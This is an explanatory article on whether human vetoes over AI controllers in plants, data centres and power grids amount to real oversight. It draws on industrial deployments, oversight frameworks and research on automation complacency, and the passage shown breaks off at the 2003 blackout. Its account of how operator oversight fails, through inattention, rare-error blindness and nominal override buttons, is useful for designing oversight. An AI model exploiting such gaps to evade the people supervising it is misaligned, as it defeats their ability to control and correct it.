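# Human override of AI in critical infrastructure: when a veto is real oversight

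## What is a human veto over AI, and where is it relied on?

A human veto, or override, is a person's power to cancel a change made by an AI system. Suppose that an AI system in a chemical plant lowers the target level of the liquid in a distillation column from 50 per cent to 46. Engineers call this target a setpoint, and an ordinary controller keeps the liquid at that level by opening and closing a valve. The new setpoint appears on a screen in the control room. The operator on shift can let the level fall, or cancel the change and restore the old setpoint. Vendors and plant owners commonly cite this veto when they explain why it is safe to hand control to AI.

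Such assurances matter most in critical infrastructure, the facilities and networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water works, gas processing and large chemical plants. These run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Errors there have physical consequences that correcting a setting does not undo. For example, restoring the setpoint will not repair a pump that ran dry because the level in the column fell too far.

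### Veto and approval

A human veto over AI is the power to block, reverse or stop what an AI does when the AI acts by itself unless a person intervenes. A person who watches the AI and holds this power is called a human on the loop. A human in the loop, by contrast, must approve the AI's action before it happens.

Approval and a veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are busy with an alarm elsewhere or because nobody is reading that screen. The setpoint stays at 50 per cent under approval but goes to 46 under a veto. Approval can still fail as a check, since a person can click "accept" all day without reading. But if nobody is there to approve, the plant stays as it was, which is no help if it needed the change.

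Requiring approval also takes more of a person's time than a veto. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for large buildings that picks a dozen values every five minutes. That makes 288 decisions and nearly 3,500 values a day, and a person who had to approve them all would do little else. With a veto, the same person has to act only when something looks wrong.

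Their trials also give a good practical reason to keep a person there, since a veto is supposed to cover the rules that nobody thought to include. Before the AI could run, the building managers had to write down every rule it must obey. They could tell at once whether a given situation broke a rule, but they could not list all the rules in advance. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on the AI's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that might follow. Even then, the rules sometimes conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action.

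### The layers of an industrial control system

What a person can veto depends on where the AI is used in the control system. Engineers usually divide industrial control into levels, using the Purdue Model. The levels and AI uses below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The last column adds the point at which a person can typically intervene.

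| Level | Equipment | Typical use of AI | Where a person can cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Supplies data for training models | At the equipment, by hand, if it has a local control |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | By switching a control loop to manual |
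| 2: local supervision | The control system and its operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults | By changing a setpoint or switching the AI off |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators | By declining the recommendation |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow and analysis | Through ordinary management |

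PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loops, a technique about a century old, do most of the minute-to-minute work. A loop controlling liquid level, for example, measures the level, subtracts it from the setpoint, and moves the valve according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Many plants also use advanced process control, which calculates setpoints for these loops using a mathematical model of the process.

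In the technical overview of its first plant trial, Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes three ways AI can enter this arrangement. The AI may suggest a setpoint to the operator, who decides whether to enter it. It may enter the setpoint itself. Or it may set the valve directly, with no conventional control loop between the AI and the equipment.

When an AI only suggests an action, the operator decides whether to approve it. When the AI enters setpoints itself, the operator has a veto. Using this veto is comparatively low-risk, because the control loop still works and can hold the process at the old setpoint. An AI that moves the valve directly replaces the loop, so when an operator stops it, another system or a person has to take over the valve.

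The safety instrumented system is an automatic layer, separate from the stack, that brings a plant to a safe state (one in which the equipment can remain without causing harm) when a measured limit is crossed. If the pressure in a vessel passes its limit, this system might shut off the feed, whatever the AI or the operator has commanded. It is not a veto, because no person decides anything at that moment, though companies tend to mention the two together. It also responds only when a sensor reading crosses a limit that somebody chose, so a column can drift into making bad product, or wear out a pump, without triggering it. Operators usually have an emergency shutdown as well, which is a veto over the whole process, including the AI, but is expensive to use.

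### Chemical and gas plants

The fullest public account of an AI moving valves in a working plant concerns a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Rain and changes in air temperature disturb the process. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control could handle these disturbances, so operators set two valves by hand, around the clock. In August 2020 Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, which then owned the plant, began a project to have a reinforcement-learning system control those valves. Such a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score.

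The handover went in stages. The AI first practised on a simulator of the plant, where it needed only about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers then checked it against past and live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. A human was still in the loop at this stage. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account based on interviews with plant staff, describes operators entering the AI's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. The AI set the valves directly only after that. It ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, until scheduled maintenance.

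Yokogawa reported that operators only had to monitor and that "basically, no human intervention was required", which leaves room for some intervention. A Yokogawa vice president, writing in Chemical Processing, said without that qualification that the AI needed no manual intervention. According to the same article, the trial would count as a success only if the column ran for at least 30 days totally under the AI's control. An operator who stopped the AI in the second week would therefore have put the result of the trial in doubt.

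The operators had a veto. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries about the AI because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could "simply stop the AI" and return to normal operation. But one of them also said that during the 35 days, operators called his mobile phone several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of.

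Those phone calls are the closest thing to a public override record from any of these deployments. The account comes from a vendor's promotional material, but it is probably true, because the vendor had no reason to invent nervous operators. The calls show that people in the control room noticed the AI's unfamiliar behaviour and considered using the veto, and that at least some operators asked first. The account does not include the answers, but the companies reported continuous AI control for the whole period, so it seems that nobody stopped the AI.

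ENEOS Materials has since taken over the plant, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that the new owner had formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa says the AI uses 40 per cent less steam than manual control and that operators no longer need to make manual inputs. The AI keeps the liquid level within about 5 per cent of its target, and staff put its reliability at "100%". They also say it can work both valves at once, which a person cannot.

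Conventional automation had already failed on these two valves, so an operator who vetoes the AI would return to a "normal" operation in which a person sets them by hand. A Yokogawa inventor of the algorithm told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that staff must still monitor the AI from the control room, as they do with older kinds of control. Neither company has published whether, or how often, anyone has stopped the AI since it was adopted.

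Yokogawa's next large deployment, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, has higher stakes. Several coordinated AI agents directly control acid gas removal, which uses a chemical solvent to strip carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of raw gas. The companies introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reports early reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in solvent and steam use and about 5 per cent in power use. It also reports "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention", but gives no figure. The announcement does not describe how an operator would override the agents.

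A fall in manual intervention counts there as a benefit, and it does reduce workload. But "manual intervention" covers both routine work, such as trimming a valve because the old automation could not manage it, and oversight, which means stopping an AI that is about to do harm. The project was meant to take over the routine work. A plant that reports only the total number of interventions cannot show that routine work fell while operators remained able to stop the AI.

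### Cooling for data centres and buildings

Google has publicly described its move from approval to veto. In 2016 it began using an AI system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators vetted and carried out the recommendations. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. Operators had pushed for the change because acting on the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision".

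In the version that Gamble and Gao describe, the AI takes a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards actions that it is unsure about or that would break a safety constraint, then sends the best remaining ones to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before carrying them out. Operators set the limits within which the AI may act, and their commands override the AI's. They can also leave AI mode at any time, which hands control to ordinary rule-based automation. The system can also leave AI mode automatically if it breaks a constraint.

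This is a much better fallback than the one at Yokkaichi, because the older automation can do the job, if less efficiently. Gamble and Gao plot the energy savings over nine months, from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent, but they do not report how many times an operator left AI mode or the system did so on its own.

Sources disagree about whether this system used reinforcement learning, though the answer makes little difference to the operator's veto. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists it as deployed reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source that rules out a more conventional predictive controller. Luo and colleagues, many of them at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, describe the core algorithm of their building controller as reinforcement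 learning and say it is similar to the one in the data centres.

The later building trials are more informative about the switch itself. Working with Trane, a supplier of building control systems, Luo and colleagues ran their controller for three months at a university's cooling plant and three months at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Engineers had modified the buildings' control system so it could switch safely between the AI and its normal rules. The system could also change an unsafe action before passing it on.

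The researchers alternated daily between the AI and the fallback to compare their energy use fairly, and found savings of 9 and 13 per cent. This also tested the handover between them repeatedly, in both directions, for months on real equipment. Few deployments can offer as much evidence. It proves that the handover worked on schedule with engineers paying close attention, but not that it would work in an emergency. The researchers also mention occasions when the AI got "kicked out" of control, some of which led them to faulty sensor data, but they discuss those faults without giving a count.

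These buildings are not critical infrastructure, and the trials ended. There is still little evidence from lasting deployments, even for cooling, the application with the longest history. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review published this September, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with how sophisticated the algorithms have become.

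### Power companies

Electric utilities have mostly kept AI in an advisory role. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that, as of October 2026, they use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

In these applications the AI does not control equipment, and a planner who distrusts a forecast can ignore it. A wrong forecast can still cause harm. If the forecast of tomorrow evening's electricity demand is too low, the utility may schedule too few power stations, and when the shortage comes, the operator in the control room will have no AI action to cancel.

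Grids contain a great deal of automation that acts without human approval. Protective relays have for generations opened breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault. But it is hard to find public accounts of a machine-learning system that is allowed to open breakers or dispatch power stations on a transmission grid without a person's approval.

There is no published record of how often utility staff reject an AI system's recommendations, and many utilities may be unable to produce one. An expert quoted by Wilden believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Without a log of the system's decisions, a utility cannot calculate its override rate, which is the share of those decisions that operators block or change.

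### Present, unused and untried

So an override can exist in the design without ever being used or tested. If no operator at Yokkaichi has stopped the AI since 2022, the column may have run so well that there was nothing to stop. But the operators may also have given up watching it closely, or they may sometimes see something odd and still feel that they ought to phone someone first. The switch may also have stopped working after a software update. All of these would leave the same record of zero overrides.

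Plant engineers face this problem with relief valves. A valve that has not opened in ten years might be sound or might be rusted shut, so they take it out and test it. An override of an AI system requires more testing because it involves a person as well as a mechanism. The tests must cover whether the switch works and whether the operator would notice the problem, have time to act and feel free to do so. A nominal veto is an override that exists in the design or the rulebook but would probably not prevent harm when needed. The companies have published nothing about Yokkaichi, Fadhili or Google's data centres that would let an outsider tell whether the vetoes there are nominal.

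## What separates real oversight from a veto on paper?

An operator can have a veto and still be unable to prevent harm. Several recent accounts of human oversight propose what else the operator needs, and they are easiest to compare on a single case.

One example is an AI that controls switching on a power transmission grid. The grid's lines meet at substations, where operators can reroute power by changing which lines connect to each other. They do this to relieve overloaded lines, which can be disconnected if the overload persists, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains. Even a small test grid has a very large number of possible switching actions, which is part of AI's appeal.

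Suppose one power line is at 97 per cent of its limit and demand is rising. The AI orders a substation to reconnect two lines to send some of the power along another route. The order appears on the operator's screen, and the AI carries it out after two minutes unless the operator cancels it. But the AI has no data on a repair crew that is about to switch off a line on that route. Once the crew does so, the diverted power will overload a third line, and part of a town may lose its supply. The operator can prevent this by cancelling the order and relieving the first line another way, perhaps by asking a power station to reduce its output.

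This AI is hypothetical and has more authority than the tools grid companies are known to use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. It gives operators evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, recommends a veto for stable systems and human control before execution where an error could cause major harm. By that standard, an order that could black out a town should need approval. An owner might still choose a veto, because there may not be time to approve the remedy for an overload.

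### What the operator needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They name four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each condition is necessary, and the four together are sufficient.

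A person has causal power when they can make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does an arrangement that ignores their actions by default. A button that halts a whole production line is still a real option, even if it is an unattractive one. On the grid, the operator needs both a working cancel button and another way to relieve the first power line, because cancelling leaves that line close to its limit.

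Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. The operator needs to know about the repair work and connect it with the order on the screen before the two minutes are up, but does not need to understand how the AI chose that order.

Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues define it, means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through. Drunk or exhausted operators lack it, and so do alert, sober ones whose work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The job itself may therefore be at fault when an operator misses one bad order among thousands of good ones.

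Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else affected. An operator who spots the problem but lets the order through to avoid paperwork fails this condition. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can backfire this way, because people who must file a report after each override may decide not to override.

Job design affects motivation too. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The participants were psychologists and computer scientists in a short exercise, so the result is weak evidence of how a grid operator would feel after a year of shifts. But it suggests that telling people to check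 everything is a poor way to keep them engaged.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make a person morally responsible for the result. This gives them a formula:

Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions

The records can look the same whether an operator could not have stopped the bad order or could have and did not bother. The formula separates these cases, and the operator is to blame only in the second.

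Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much of each condition is enough, since they leave that to the context. An owner whose operators would catch half of the AI's dangerous orders could therefore accept all four conditions and still not know whether catching half was enough.

### Taking part in a decision and correcting it

It also matters whether an operator must approve a decision or can only veto it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first role constitutive and the second corrective, and compare them to a gate and a switch respectively. They argue that the two roles differ in kind, although a well-known scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels, as though a veto merely gave the machine slightly more authority.

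Having a veto or being required to give approval is not enough for oversight, since even a person whose approval is required may give it without thinking. For Baum and Laux, an overseer has a corrective role, is "systematically prepared" for it, and can consciously monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks from AI. A well-trained operator with a veto may therefore protect the grid better than a careless one whose approval is required.

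An operator who watches carefully all month and cancels nothing has no effect on the orders that go through, but the watching does change what would have happened to a bad order. Baum and Laux consider this a large part of effective oversight. On their view, oversight can be excellent even when the override rate is zero.

People can come to see a situation through the system they are supposed to check. If a grid operator relies entirely on the AI's forecast to know what the next hour will look like, a wrong forecast will make a wrong order look right. A repair schedule on a separate screen would give the operator something to check the AI against.

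Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. They use "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. "Oversight" covers after-the-fact review, management and governance, which detect failures, correct them or create incentives to avoid them. A person watching in real time is doing "active oversight", but can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control.

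On the grid, spotting the bad order is oversight and cancelling it is control. A manager who reads the log the next morning and discovers that the AI never checks the repair schedule is also doing oversight. That discovery comes too late to stop this blackout, but it may prevent the next one.

The two papers therefore use "oversight" differently, though their requirements for the operator would probably be the same. The distinction between oversight and control is still useful in practice, because when an owner says a plant has human oversight, a regulator can ask which control the overseer would use and whether it would take effect before the harm occurs.

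Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures essential. They suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. For the grid, these would be the share of orders someone reviews, the share of faults they spot, and the share of those faults they fix. Some systems act too fast, or are too poorly understood, for anyone to supervise them meaningfully. Manheim and Homewood say the companies that build or use a system must argue that their methods are sufficient for the particular risk.

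### Authority, evidence and other people's knowledge

Everything so far concerns the person at the screen, but in the grid example the people who know about the repair are out in a field. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) treats stopping a machine as an institutional practice and asks four questions about it.

Perez's first question is what can be stopped, and with what side effects. Cancelling one order, reversing a completed switching action and turning off the AI are different powers, and an operator may have only some of them. The second question is who may stop it, and whether the operator needs a supervisor's agreement. The third is what evidence justifies a stop. Under the grid's rules, an operator's suspicion might be enough, or the operator might need a reading above some limit, which would come too late here. The last question is whose knowledge counts, for example whether the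 operator can cancel the order on the repair crew's word if they phone the control room.

California answered that last question for its oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A grid operator who has not heard about the repair lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Asking Perez's question helps to find the cause, which may be that the crew has no recognised way to raise the alarm.

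Good answers to all four questions do not guarantee that anyone will act. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a Boston-area station and his shirt tightened around his throat. The danger was visible, the stop button was marked and anyone was allowed to press it. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes, though two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign worked.

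Trained professionals also fail to use stops. Perez cites an aviation finding that pilots break off only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. In most of these cases that involved physical harm, the technical means to stop the system were missing. A database of harmful incidents will miss most cases in which someone intervened successfully, so the 80 per cent is not a failure rate for vetoes. The finding about physical harm is more relevant to infrastructure, and it is a reason to check the stopping mechanism before blaming the operator.

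### What owners wrongly take for granted

An owner may assume that its operators meet all these conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against a dozen such assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The table lists them and adds a way each could fail on the grid.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail on the grid |
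|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | A storm produces power flows unlike any in the training data |
| The system will hand over to a person in unusual cases | The AI issues its order as normal, because nothing marks the case as unusual |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The operator sees the order first and looks for reasons why it is right |
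| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The operator lets everything through, so in effect the AI decides |
| Operators have the authority to decide | The operator feels obliged to phone a manager first |
| People and machines work better together | The operator cancels good orders and misses bad ones |
| Operators have adequate means to override | The cancel button is three screens away |
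| Explanations improve oversight | A clear explanation of the order omits the repair work |
| Oversight can make up for the system's flaws | The owner cuts testing short because "the operator will catch it" |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody has told the operator when to cancel |
| Operators are able to do it | After six quiet hours, the operator needs four minutes to grasp the problem |
| Operators have fitting intentions | The owner rewards shifts with few interruptions |

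The EDPS supports its list with cases from welfare, medicine, policing and transport. In Poland, advisers at employment offices could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong AI recommendations led to worse choices of antidepressant when they came with simple explanations. These cases show that a formal power to override can have little effect in practice, and that an explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. They cannot show how common such problems are on a grid, because control rooms differ from employment offices in training, tools and culture.

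All these accounts agree that the person must be able to recognise a problem and respond before the harm occurs, and that a stop button alone does not ensure this. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because some of the papers share authors and the EDPS adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues.

The clearest disagreement is about motives. Sterz and colleagues include good intentions in their definition, whereas Baum and Laux require preparation and the capacity to intervene. The grid example supports including motives in some form, since an operator who will not press the button provides no more protection than one who cannot. An owner cannot inspect an operator's intentions directly, but it can check what its rules reward and punish.

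### Ability and track record

An owner could claim to meet most of these conditions on paper. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking such a claim, with the EU's AI Act in mind. An auditor can work through a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button", or researchers can observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override the right decisions. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor who uses one may pass oversight that does not work. Tests are expensive, their results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as the AI and the staff change.

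Oversight is better defined as the ability to intervene well than as a record of doing so, because an operator whose AI never made a mistake would have no such record but could still be overseeing it. An override button is very weak evidence of that ability.

A count of overrides is not much better evidence of real oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often people reject or correct an AI's output, why they do so and how long they spend on reviews, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. An operator who cancels a fifth of the AI's switching orders may be catching real mistakes, or may distrust the AI and be cancelling good orders.

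A more direct test is to plant a harmless error and see whether operators catch it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with people who used an AI agent for programming tasks. It distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the planted defect). A grid operator could feel alert, open every relevant screen and still miss the conflict with the repair work. An owner can test for this safely by running the scenario in a simulator.

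Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right standard, but it is hard to apply directly to a grid. Large blackouts are rare and have many causes, so an owner could wait decades for enough of them to compare. An owner should be able to show that its operators catch faults in realistic tests before claiming that its veto works, but it does not need a record of overrides that prevented real harm.

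### Accountability without safety

Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as a separate goal, which meaningful oversight can support but does not guarantee. Some owners may defend a weak veto by saying that at least somebody answers for what the AI does, but that doesn't make the veto meaningful oversight.

The formula of Sterz and colleagues shows when a veto can provide accountability without safety. Suppose the grid operator knew about the repair, saw the bad order and had time to cancel it, but let it through to avoid writing a report. The operator is morally responsible for the blackout, so the veto made it possible to hold someone to account, but it did not protect the town.

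If the button was dead or two minutes was too short, the operator lacked the power or the knowledge that responsibility requires, so blaming them would be unjust. Perez cites the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame without having had control. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

A veto can count as a means of accountability if the operator could have acted, but that does not make it a safety measure, and an owner should not cite it as one. Even without a veto, investigators can learn what went wrong from a good log, and a company can name a manager who answers for the decision to use the AI.

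### A working test

For safety, the accounts come down to one test. A veto is real oversight if the operator's presence would probably change the outcome when the AI is about to cause harm, and nominal if it wouldn't. The test covers only those occasions because an operator who cancels good orders also changes outcomes. If other automation would have blocked the dangerous order anyway, the operator's veto added nothing on that occasion.

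For the answer to be yes, the following links must all hold:

1. **Notice.** The operator sees the order and realises that something may be wrong.
2. **Judge.** They work out that the repair makes the order dangerous, and that cancelling it is better than letting it run.
3. **Be free to act.** They have the authority to cancel and do not expect to suffer for using it.
4. **Act in time.** They do all this within the two minutes.
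5. **Have the mechanism respond.** The cancel command reaches the AI or the substation, and the switching does not happen.
6. **Keep the system running.** Somebody, or some simpler automation, relieves the first line without the AI's help.

A veto works only if every link works, so it is no more reliable than its weakest link. The sixth is the easiest to overlook, because by then the override has done what its designers intended. If the operator cancels the order in time but nobody can take load off the first line, that line may overload instead, and the town could still lose power.

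## Can operators who rarely intervene notice when they should?

An operator has to notice that something is wrong before cancelling a bad order, and this tends to get harder as the automation gets better. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about process plants, explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. The paper observes that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. Much of the rest is watching the automation in case it fails, which people are bad at.

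Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms. But somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, and operators who have had no trouble from them for a long time will not be checking. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

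Even an operator who stayed alert would struggle to judge what the computer was doing. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the owner installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should be trusted to overrule it.

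Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak. The controller gradually opens the inlet valve to hold the level, so the level on the screen stays normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements of this kind, and to fail obviously rather than gradually.

"Impossible" is probably too strong, as one of the experiments below suggests, and Bainbridge was arguing from other people's studies. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of her argument through case studies, concludes that the ironies remain even though technology has become faster and more reliable.

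### Steady automation and complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less after finding it reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report, describes one such experiment with 24 adults. Each person kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four meters, all at the same time. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a meter's pointer drifted away from the centre. The computer caught and corrected most of these faults. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed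 on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed but should concentrate on the other two jobs. In one group, the computer consistently caught 14 of the 16 faults for some people and 9 for others. In the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

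The two groups began with similar detection rates. After 40 minutes, people with the changeable computer were catching more than 80 per cent of its misses, while the rate for those with the steady computer stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching anything. The steady group then improved but never did as well as the other group.

Surprisingly, it made no difference to the steady group whether the computer missed two or seven faults every ten minutes, so the rarity of misses doesn't explain this result. Parasuraman and colleagues think that people form an early judgement of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then stop revising it. That should worry the owner of an AI whose performance hardly varies from month to month.

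In the 1993 paper, however, people whose only job was watching the meters caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. The sessions were about as long as the half-hour limit and faults came every few minutes, so this result doesn't refute Bainbridge. It does suggest that a person with no other duties could watch an AI well for a short time, although few owners install an AI and then pay someone only to watch it.

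How much of a task is automated also matters. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but coped worse when it failed. They were most likely to cope worse once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. An AI that recommends a setpoint is already selecting an action, so keeping a human in the loop would not by itself avoid the problem.

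### Rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets rarely appear, which researchers now call the low-prevalence effect. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, described an example that Wolfe drew from laboratory experiments. A typical searcher sees the same 20 X-ray images of bags containing weapons twice, once in a stack of 40 bags and once in a stack of 1,000.

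Later researchers found the same effect in experts and in much larger samples of searches. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how well specialists read the same mammograms in everyday clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

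| Search | Targets found when common | Targets found when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons in bags, laboratory | About 16 of 20 (half of bags) | 11 or 12 of 20 (2 per cent of bags) |
| Cancers in mammograms, specialists | 88 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Forbidden items, screening game | 92 per cent (items above 1 per cent) | 27 per cent (items below 0.15 per cent) |

People who search for rare targets also raise fewer false alarms. The usual explanation is that they demand more evidence before they report a target and give up sooner when they see nothing (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*).

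Both habits make sense most of the time. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an AI's orders is dangerous, and that an operator catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones but mistakenly cancels one in a hundred of the good ones. Over 10,000 orders, the operator will make about 100 needless cancellations and probably one correct one. At 288 orders a day, the pace of the building controller described earlier, that takes about five weeks. Anyone would learn from this to be slower to cancel, which reduces needless cancellations but also makes the operator less likely to cancel the dangerous order.

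Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, which presents the mammography research, reports that screening misses 20 or 30 per cent of cancers and suggests that rarity may account for about half of those misses. It also warns that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect of rarity, so telling operators to stay alert because the next order might be the dangerous one is unlikely to achieve much.

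Some evidence suggests that rarity is not a general cause. When other experimenters let searchers correct their last answer, the searchers caught their own mistakes, so some of the laboratory misses came from responding too quickly. Haste is a less plausible explanation for misses by specialists reading mammograms, but it may still matter in a control room, where an operator could dismiss an order with one click and have no reason to look at it again.

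### What carries over to trained operators

Training doesn't seem to remove these effects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it.

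The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to operators. Volunteers with ten minutes of practice faced a fault every few minutes, whereas an operator might wait months for the AI's first serious mistake. No experiment above tested anything so rare, and the trend suggests that detection would be worse. But unlike the volunteers, operators know the process, have alarms and colleagues, and may get more than one look. A liquid level that drifts for an hour stays on the screen the whole time, while a bag passes the screener only once. It is hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the rarity of mistakes, and the answer probably differs between a slow distillation column and a fast grid.

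The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask about stopping the AI did so during its first 35 days in control, before anyone had much time to get used to it. The behaviour that worried them seems to have been harmless, since the AI carried on. Operators who notice strange behaviour in an AI's first month may still be unable to recognise when it is doing something wrong in its fourth year.

### The blackout of August 2003

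On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to 50 million people across eight US states and Canada, as Shepard (2003) reported in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. Trained operators were supervising the grid through software that they relied on to warn them of problems, though no AI was involved. *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructed almost minute by minute what the operators knew.

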